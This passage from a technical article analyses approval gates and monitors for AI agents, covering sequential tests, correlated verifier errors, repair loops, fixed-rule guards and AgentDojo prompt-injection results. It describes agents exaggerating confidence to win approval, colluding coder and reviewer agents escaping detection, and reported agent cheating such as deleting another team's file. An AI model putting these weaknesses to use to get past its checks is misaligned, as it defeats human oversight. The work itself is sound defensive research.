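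When research is free and delay does no harm, this commitment eliminates both kinds of error. When research is expensive, Henry and Ottaviani find that society can do better if the company decides when to ask for a final decision, because the company then abandons fewer good products. However, their measure of social welfare includes the company's profit. There is no obvious reason to count an AI agent's training reward in the same way, so this result may not apply to a gate.

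After approval, the applicant may prefer less evidence. *Persuading the Principal to Wait* shows how a drug company can keep its product on the market by spreading out its trials to delay the results. A developer whose agent has standing permission would have a similar reason to delay grading the agent's work, so someone else should set the grading schedule.

### An agent that reports its own confidence

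Some gates approve an action if the agent says it is confident enough. Lovén, Do and colleagues (2026), in *The Behavioral Credibility Trilemma*, prove that this creates a conflict when the agent's reward depends on both accurate confidence and freedom to act. Suppose an action has a true probability of success $p$ and the agent reports $r$. With a standard penalty for inaccurate reports, its expected payoff, apart from a term that $r$ doesn't affect, is

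$$-w_C(r-p)^2+w_A\,q(r)\,R$$

where $q(r)$ is the chance of approval, $R$ is the reward for the task, and $w_C$ and $w_A$ are the weights on calibration and autonomy. Without the second term, the best report is the truth.

Suppose the gate approves any action with a reported confidence of at least 90%. An agent below that level gains by reporting exactly 90% if

$$0.9-p<\sqrt{\frac{w_AR}{w_C}}$$

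If $w_AR/w_C$ is 0.04, the right-hand side is 0.2. The agent then gets approval for any action with more than a 70% chance of success. If the chance of approval instead equaled the reported confidence, the agent would exaggerate by only 2 percentage points, but detecting a 2-point exaggeration takes about 100 times as many graded tasks as detecting a 20-point one.

If an agent can't do some tasks reliably, it can't be as helpful, calibrated and autonomous as possible all at once (the "trilemma"). It can ask for permission when unsure, exaggerate its confidence, or choose easier actions that it can honestly report as safe.

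The gate can still make good decisions from inaccurate reports. If $w_AR/w_C$ were 0.0025, agents would exaggerate by at most 5 percentage points to get approval. A designer who knew this could set the gate at 95%, and it would approve exactly the actions with at least a 90% chance of success. With a ratio of 0.04, however, the gate would have to require 110% confidence, and in practice the designer may not know the ratio at all.

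Lovén and colleagues tested their predictions in 540 configurations of an experiment that generates several answers and selects the one with the highest reward. All five predictions held, and the results replicated on two other families of open-weight models. The results show that selecting for such a reward favors exaggeration, but they don't show how much deployed agents exaggerate.

One of their remedies is to separate roles. A gate can do this by relying on a verifier that gains nothing from approval, or by treating the agent's stated confidence as one more piece of evidence and measuring how often that confidence is wrong.

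### When several agents influence one another

An agent's best choice can also depend on what other agents do. *Anytime Detection of Strategic Deviations in Multi-Agent Systems* (Gauthier, Bach and Jordan, 2026) uses e-values to test whether agents in a repeated game are playing a Nash equilibrium, in which no player can increase its average payoff by changing only its own action.

After each round, the monitor compares each player's payoff with what every alternative action would have earned. With payoffs between 0 and 1, let $X_t$ be the actual payoff minus the alternative one. A bettor on that alternative updates its wealth by

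$$W_t=W_{t-1}(1-\lambda X_t)$$

so it gains whenever the alternative would have been better. The monitor raises an alarm if any bettor's wealth reaches $m/\beta$, where $m$ is the total number of actions across all players. For two agents with three actions each and a 5% false-alarm limit, the threshold is 120. If one agent could gain 0.2 per round by switching, a bettor who knew this in advance would need about 240 rounds in the worst case. If the size of the gain is unknown, the paper guarantees only that detection takes at most about 2,500 rounds on average.

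Agents can be in equilibrium and still behave badly, though. Suppose a coding agent and a reviewing agent both earn a reward for every change that the reviewer approves. If the reviewer approves everything, neither agent can gain by changing its strategy, so the monitor has nothing to flag. A reviewer that rejects bad changes gives up rewards, and the monitor will eventually flag it.

Their extension to games in which conditions change is more useful for approval because it can test whether agents follow a specified policy. An operator could choose a policy that requires honest reviews. The version for repeated games also assumes that agents choose their actions independently from the same distribution in every round, which is unlikely while they are learning.

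### Is the applicant the model or its developer?

A contract can deter an applicant only if the applicant bears the cost and receives the reward. A drug company pays for its trials and keeps the profits, but an AI model does neither, so a fee affects the model's behavior only if its training or instructions make it take the fee into account.

The analogy could hold during training. If a model earns 100 points for each task the gate allows it to complete and loses 3 for each request, training will favor submitting bad actions whenever the gate approves more than 3% of them. If there is no penalty for requests, any chance of false approval gives the model an incentive to submit bad actions. Codex interrupts an agent after several denials, which puts some penalty on bad requests.

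The developer is a closer match for the drug company, because it pays for the tests and earns revenue from the model. A test of 54 runs at $10 each costs $540. If passing it wins a contract worth $100,000, the false approval rate must be at most 0.54% to deter a developer who knows that its agent is bad. *AgentAssay*'s example allows 10%. A test with that rate may be fine for a developer checking its own agent, but it would be a poor one for a customer to rely on.

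*Anytime Contracts for AI Services* (Velasevic, Saig and Mazumdar, 2026) applies this reasoning to AI model providers. A provider might secretly use a cheaper model than the one it promised. On a set of software tasks, Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded 61% of the time and Claude 3.7 Sonnet 50%, but Opus cost 3.4 times as much to run. If a customer pays per success and leaves after the first one, the provider receives the same payment with either model, but earning it with Opus costs about 2.75 times as much.

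Their contract pays a fixed amount if, when the customer leaves, the results are at least as probable under the promised model as under the cheaper one. For these two models, that means success on at least about 56% of tasks. The payment is large enough to make the better model worthwhile no matter when the customer leaves.

Under this rule, an honest provider that used Opus goes unpaid 63% of the time if the customer leaves after the first failure. A more lenient cutoff reduces this risk but requires a larger payment.

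The contract also assumes that customers have enough bargaining power to set its terms. *Auditing a Moving Target* (2026) finds that all the AI providers' contracts it examined let the provider change or discontinue the service, and none guarantees that a particular model will stay the same. A developer could therefore pass a test with one model and later supply another, unless the approval covers only the version tested.

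Even if a contract binds the developer, the operator has to control which queries and results the model can choose. A developer with every reason to be honest may still train a model that exaggerates its confidence.

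## Which assumptions fail in practice, and would fixed rules do better?

A gate can also fail when nobody is trying to mislead it. One common reason is that its verifiers repeat one another's mistakes.

### Verifiers that share mistakes

Suppose the verifier in the running example always votes "safe" on 5% of unsafe actions and votes "safe" 30% of the time on the rest. The test then approves about 5.6% of unsafe actions instead of 0.6%. Stricter thresholds can bring this closer to 5% but never below it, however many votes the gate collects.

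The blind spot also limits how strong the evidence from the votes can be. An unsafe action gets only safe votes at least 5% of the time, and a safe action does so at most 100% of the time, so the likelihood ratio from any number of safe votes is at most 20. Approval requires a ratio of 95, but the test wrongly calculates 243 after five straight safe votes.

Asking several different models helps less than it would if their errors were independent. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, gave nine models from seven families 1,000 questions about whether one sentence follows from another. On 51 of them, all nine models were wrong, while independent errors would have produced fewer than one such case. When all nine gave the same answer, it was right 90.9% of the time, compared with the 99.99% that independence would imply.

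If φ is the average correlation between two models' errors, then $k$ models are worth about

$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{k}{1+(k-1)\varphi}$$

independent votes. Kohli measured a φ of 0.39, so the nine votes were worth about 2.2, and even an unlimited number of similar models would be worth only 2.6. The formula describes averages of votes, not likelihood ratios, but it gives a rough idea of the problem. In the running example, 2.6 safe votes would multiply the odds by about 17, so a panel of any size would fall short of the 95 needed for approval.

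Kohli deliberately included questions on which people disagree, so some of the shared errors may be reasonable readings, and the models tested are well behind today's best. But the panel was also worth only 2.0 independent votes on a different task, choosing the better of two responses. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found that ten other models were together worth 3.5 independent votes, and that changing the model family, prompt style or training seed didn't remove the shared errors. In Kohli's tests, cleverer ways of combining votes closed at most 11% of the gap between the panel and independent voters, even with access to the right answers.

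One reply is to vary how the question is presented. *From Discovery to Decision* (Li and Li, 2026) had a model sort lists of words, with the input shuffled differently for each call. Single answers were no more accurate, but the most common answer was right 21.1 percentage points more often. Shuffling spread the errors over many different wrong answers, so a wrong answer was less likely to win the vote. A verifier that votes "safe" or "unsafe" can give only one wrong answer, so shuffling would help a gate only if it made the verifier catch some unsafe actions that it otherwise always misses.

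Evidence that doesn't come from a language model may help more. *Blind to the Pivotal Vote* (2026) looks for such evidence and argues that an average such as $n_{\text{eff}}$ can miss a signal that matters only in a small group of cases. For example, a bank record might add little to most decisions about payments but settle the few that all the models get wrong.

The designer can also measure the shared errors directly by running the whole test on known unsafe actions and counting how many it approves. This treats all the votes on an action as one observation, as *E-valuator* does with scores. If the test approves none of about 300 unsafe actions, the designer can be 95% confident that the false approval rate on similar actions is below 1%.

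Without such data, the designer has to allow for the worst case. For a gate that blocks if any verifier raises a flag, Ray gives limits that hold however the verifiers' errors overlap. If two verifiers each miss 30% of unsafe actions and flag 10% of safe ones, together they will miss between 0% and 30% of unsafe actions and flag between 10% and 20% of safe ones. The second verifier might catch no additional unsafe actions and still double the false alarms.

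### Sending rejected work back for repair

Many gates return a rejected action to the agent with a reason, then check the revised version. Wu, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Verify, Repair, Repeat, or Stop?*, study such loops where both the verifier and the repairer make mistakes. As with the earlier interventions, another repair helps on average only if the current plan is likely enough to be wrong. If repairs fix 30% of wrong plans and break 20% of right ones, the loop should stop once the plan has a 60% chance of being right.

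In a stress test with a mismatched prompt, five rounds of repair cut the share of school mathematics problems solved correctly from 70.0% to 11.6%. A better verifier didn't prevent this. In another test, the share fell from 72.7% to 9.7%, probably because a loop with a fixed number of rounds keeps repairing plans that are already right. In a more favorable setting, five rounds raised the share from 74.0% to 87.5%.

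The share of plans that pass verification can rise while the share that are correct falls. Suppose 70% of plans are correct at first, and the verifier passes 90% of correct plans and 30% of wrong ones, so 72% pass. If repairs leave only 50% of plans correct but make the wrong ones more convincing, so that the verifier passes 60% of them, the pass rate rises to 75%. This can happen only if the verifier's error rates change between rounds. If they stayed fixed and the verifier did better than chance, the pass rate would fall whenever the share of correct plans fell.

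Wu and colleagues use eight votes per round to estimate whether the current plan is right, and stop when another repair would probably do more harm than good. In the first stress test, 72.2% of final solutions were right, far better than with five forced repairs but not clearly better than with none (70.0%). With a verifier that could hardly tell right plans from wrong ones, only 22.3% of solutions were right, compared with 80.3% without repair. A simpler rule, which kept the existing plan unless a new one got at least five more of the eight votes, scored 79.3%.

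### Rare harm and thousands of decisions

If ten of 10,000 actions are unsafe, a test that blocks 5% of safe actions, the most it is allowed, stops about 500 safe actions and nearly all the unsafe ones, so about 98% of its blocks are false alarms. The test in the running example has error rates below its limits and blocks only 1.9% of safe actions, but that still means 190 false alarms, or 95% of all blocks.

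At the prices used earlier, this test would also cost far more than the harm it prevents. Its queries, about 63,000 of them, would cost 6,300 and its false alarms another 950, while approving all ten unsafe actions would cost 1,000.

The best response to frequent false alarms is to test fewer actions. In OpenAI's snapshot of Codex, only 720 of 10,000 actions needed review, because the rest stayed inside a sandbox. If ten of the 10,000 actions were unsafe and all ten were among those 720, a 5% false-alarm allowance would produce about 36 false alarms instead of 500, and more than one block in five would be correct. This works only if the sandbox makes the other actions harmless.

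The designer may not know how common bad actions are, and the rate can change greatly when a developer switches models. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, launched by the security company Gray Swan in December 2026, measures how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports rates from 0.8% for GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8% for Gemini 3.8 Flash. In one case, an agent meant to free up space deleted a large file that another team was still using.

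If a test with the running example's actual error rates checked each run for cheating, about 70% of its alarms would be false with the first model and about 1% with the second. Cheating rates in everyday use may be quite different from those in Gray Swan's scenarios, and measuring them requires a verifier. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) used a language model to label cheating in its own evaluations. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* treats the resulting rates as lower bounds because the model may miss some cases.

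An operator may want to limit the chance of even one error over a whole deployment. The simplest way is to treat the permitted error rate as a budget and divide it among the decisions. If decision $i$ gets a share $\alpha_i$, then

$$P(\text{at least one false approval})\ \le\ \sum_i\alpha_i$$

whether or not the errors are independent. To keep this chance to 1% over as many as 10,000 unsafe actions, each action gets a limit of one in a million. Approval in the running example then takes 13 straight safe votes instead of five, and Wald's estimate for a safe action rises from 5.3 queries to about 16.

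The operator doesn't need to know the number of decisions in advance. With $\alpha_i=\alpha/(i(i+1))$, the shares add up to at most α however long the deployment lasts, although the thousandth action gets only about a millionth of the budget. The operator can also give smaller shares to actions with more at stake. If a $10,000 transfer gets a hundredth of the share of a $100 transfer, the maximum expected loss from a false approval is the same for both.

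Dividing the error budget among the steps of a run requires few extra votes, but it makes the test depend much more on the votes being independent. If the verifier passes the same 5% of unsafe actions every time, extra votes can't bring the error rate down to a one-in-a-million limit. Calibrating on whole runs, as *E-valuator* does, avoids dividing the budget.

### When blocking changes what comes next

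Logs of an agent working without a gate aren't enough to predict how the gate would perform. A designer can score each logged action and count how many the gate would have blocked, but can't tell from the logs what the agent would have done after a block.

Ray proves that this information can be essential. Imagine two agents that behave identically without a gate. When a gate blocks its first action, one agent stops and the other proposes another action, which may also be a violation. Logs from ungated runs, together with the verifier's scores, can't distinguish the two agents. Suppose the scores carry no information and each proposal has a 10% chance of being a violation. A gate that must prevent every violation has to block everything, so it blocks an average of 0.9 acceptable actions per run with the first agent and 1.8 with the second.

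A gate can block fewer acceptable proposals if it takes into account what it has already blocked. In another of Ray's examples, the first proposal gets a high or a low risk score, and a block leads to one retry that always gets the low score. The retry is a violation 60% of the time if the blocked proposal had a high score, but 2% if it had a low one. To keep the chance of a violation within 5%, a gate that uses the first score when judging the retry has to block an average of 0.55 acceptable proposals per run, compared with 1.14 for a gate that applies the same cutoff rule at both steps.

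Ray also ran a small Qwen agent, with and without a gate, on AgentDojo's tasks with text planted to hijack the agent. The table shows results from 949 runs in each condition.

| Gate | Calls blocked | Attacks that succeeded | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 4.7% | 25.4% |
| Lighter gate | 12% | 3.2% | 24.3% |
| Heavier gate | 78% | 0.4% | 18.0% |

The heavier gate stopped most attacks by blocking most of what the agent tried to do. On office tasks, where no attack succeeded even without a gate, the heavier gate cut the completion rate from 26.4% to 16.3%.

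Ray then compared 389 pairs of runs with the same task and attack. Thirty-four attacks succeeded only without the heavier gate, and five succeeded only with it. For the lighter gate, the figures were 29 and 22, so it may have prevented only slightly more attacks than it caused. Ray takes the attacks that succeeded only with a gate as proof that blocking redirects the agent. Some could be due to chance, though, because the number of successful attacks without a gate also changed from 45 to 38 between two sets of runs on these tasks.

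A limit on false approvals can still hold under this feedback, as long as the verifier's error rates stay within their limits. However, the number of unsafe proposals can rise, and a cutoff calibrated on runs without the gate may no longer be appropriate. A designer therefore needs to run the agent with the gate in place before relying on the limit or the cutoff.

### When neither hypothesis is true

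Wald's test eventually picks one of its two hypotheses even if both are wrong. The betting tests make this less likely because they can test a composite hypothesis, which covers a range of possibilities. But that range can still leave out the truth, for example if an agent causes a kind of harm that the verifier doesn't recognize.

Yoshua Bengio, Michael Cohen and colleagues proposed a more cautious method in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (2024). Their gate assigns a probability to each of many theories of how the world works and updates these probabilities as evidence arrives. It then evaluates an action using a theory that is still plausible and predicts a high chance of harm, instead of using the average over all theories.

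Suppose an action has a 0.1% chance of causing harm under a theory that is 99% likely to be true, and a 20% chance under another that is 1% likely. The average chance of harm is about 0.3%, so a gate with a 1% limit would accept the action. A gate that uses the worst plausible theory would block it if it counts the second theory as plausible.

The cutoff for "plausible" can come from Ville's inequality. Let $w_0$ be the probability that the gate gives the true theory at the start, and $w_n$ its probability after $n$ observations. If the true theory generates the data, the expected value of $1/w_n$ never rises, so

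$$P(w_n\le\delta w_0\text{ for some }n)\le\delta$$

If a gate checks every theory with a probability above $\delta w_0$, the true theory will therefore be among them at all times, with probability at least $1-\delta$. The highest chance of harm among those theories is then an upper limit on the true chance. If $w_0$ is 10% and $\delta$ is 5%, the gate has to check every theory with a probability above 0.5%. This holds even if the observations aren't independent.

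The true theory still has to be on the list. A longer list makes this more likely, but it also makes the gate more cautious. With a million theories that start out equally probable, the cutoff at the same δ is one in 20 million, and for almost any action some theory above that cutoff may predict disaster. Bengio and colleagues leave building a practical guardrail as an open problem. In 2025 Bengio and others included the idea in a broader proposal for a "Scientist AI", which would explain and predict instead of pursuing goals, and could estimate the risk of another agent's actions. Bengio founded a nonprofit, LawZero, to develop the Scientist AI.

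### What a fixed rule can enforce exactly

A fixed rule avoids many of these problems because it doesn't estimate anything. A rule that limits transfers to $500 a day compares two numbers. It works equally well whether violations are common or rare, and it doesn't need a model of how the agent will react.

Ray works out which policies a gate can enforce exactly, meaning that it never allows a violation and never interferes with a run that follows the policy. For such a policy, every violation must become definite at a specific action, which the gate can then refuse. The gate must also be able to recognize that action from its record of earlier actions and facts it can trust.

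| Policy | What the gate has to know | Can a rule enforce it exactly? |
|---|---|---|
| Send no recipient more than $500 a day | Past transfers and the date | Yes |
| Send nothing after the user revokes access | Whether the user has revoked it | Yes |
| Authenticate a user before opening an account | Earlier actions | Yes |
| Follow every payment with a confirmation | What happens after the payment | Only if the gate can hold the payment |
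| Send no personal information to unapproved recipients | Who the recipient is and what the text means | Only the part about the recipient |

The fourth policy fails because the gate has to allow or refuse the payment before anyone can tell whether a confirmation will follow. If it allows the payment and no confirmation comes, it can't take the money back. If it refuses, it may block a payment that somebody would have confirmed. The last policy has to rely on a verifier that can make mistakes, because no simple check can determine whether a passage contains personal information.

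Someone also has to check that fixed rules work as intended. Ray proves that if rules can use two counters that go down as well as up, no program can always determine whether a set of rules would ever block anything. Spending caps and quotas need only counters that go up, and a program can determine this for a broad class of such rules.

### How well fixed rules have worked

Rules can make an agent more successful as well as safer. Reddy, Challaram and Basu (2026), in *Reason Less, Verify More*, tested rules on simulated airline customer service, where the booking tools accept changes that the airline's policy forbids. In 78% of failures by GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, the final booking was wrong but no tool had reported an error. Four rules that checked each change against the booking data raised the agent's success rate from 29.6% to 42.0%, and a larger repeat test showed nearly the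 same gain. With the newer GPT-5.2, the rate rose from 61.2% to 71.6%, but that test was smaller and was not repeated.

In one task, the user lies to get a cancellation that the policy forbids. Agents with the rules handled it correctly in all 16 attempts, while agents without them did so at most once in 16. The rule used the booking data, so the lie had no effect.

A rule can still be wrong, and then it makes the same mistake every time. In an audit that pooled several runs, the cancellation rule blocked 161 calls, all correctly, and accounted for nearly all of the gain. A baggage rule blocked 42 calls, 40 of them legitimate. A mistake like this is easy to correct once somebody finds it, unlike a language model's blind spot. The rules also added nothing in simulated retail tasks, where the tools already blocked most forbidden changes.

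*LEANGUARD* (Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues, 2026) proves that its rule-checking program implements the rules correctly. It includes 45 rules for retail, airline and telecom tasks, written in Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs. Without the guard, five Qwen models made at least 33 forbidden calls that took effect, in 28 of 1,390 runs. With it, none took effect. This result is true by definition, because the same rules determine which calls are forbidden and which calls the guard blocks.

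The agents completed 72.7% of tasks without the guard and 68.9% with it. When the guard also explained which rule the agent had broken, the rate was 70.9%, which is not significantly different from the rate without a guard. The explanations also cut blocked calls from 983 to 719, because agents were less likely to repeat a call the guard had just refused.

The rules covered only the parts of each policy that a program could check. A language model that judged the runs against the full policy found violations in 9.7% of runs without the guard and 6.5% of runs with the guard and explanations. Some of these judgements were mistaken, but others concerned requirements that the rules left out.

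Sankar and colleagues also tested the guard against direct attempts to make agents do harm. These attacks succeeded 57.9% of the time without the guard and 5.9% with it. But the rules for this test gave the agents no permission to change anything, so success on legitimate tasks also fell, from 53.1% to 12.5%. In telecom, where legitimate tasks rarely required changes, the attack success rate fell from 55.1% to 2.4%, while success on legitimate tasks stayed at about 75%. Designers of agents that have to make payments should expect rules this strict to produce something closer to the overall result.

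The guard checks only tool calls, so it can't stop an agent from doing harm through what it writes. In customer service and travel, attacks that relied on the text of a reply succeeded in 30.2% of runs with the guard and 41.0% without it.

### Combining rules and tests for irreversible actions

For an irreversible action, the gate can first apply every rule that it can check exactly, using records the agent can't alter. If the action violates a rule, the gate should reject it, no matter how many safe votes it receives. If the action passes, a sequential test can examine what the rules don't settle, such as whether a payment is what the user wanted. As with two separate verifiers, the gate approves the action only if it passes both checks.

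Rules can also limit the damage when the test's assumptions fail. Suppose a rule caps each payment at $500. If the test approves 0.6% of unsafe payments, the average loss is at most $3 per unsafe payment. If the verifier has the 5% blind spot described earlier, that average could rise to $28. If an attacker fools the verifier completely, the agent can lose at most $500 on each payment, and a daily cap would limit the total.

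Another option is to make the action reversible for a while. If the gate can hold a payment until a confirmation arrives, it can enforce the fourth policy in the table, and the test has time to collect more evidence. Sankar and colleagues tie each confirmation to one exact action and let the agent use it only once, so approval of one payment can't authorize another. Their system also records a single-use action as used before sending it, which prevents an agent that gets no reply from paying twice. These measures ensure that someone confirmed the payment, but not that the person read it carefully.

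For some irreversible harms, there is little a rule can check. Before an agent sends a document, a rule can confirm that the recipient is on an approved list, but deciding whether the document contains something the recipient shouldn't see still requires judgement. The gate will miss at least the leaks that none of its verifiers can detect.
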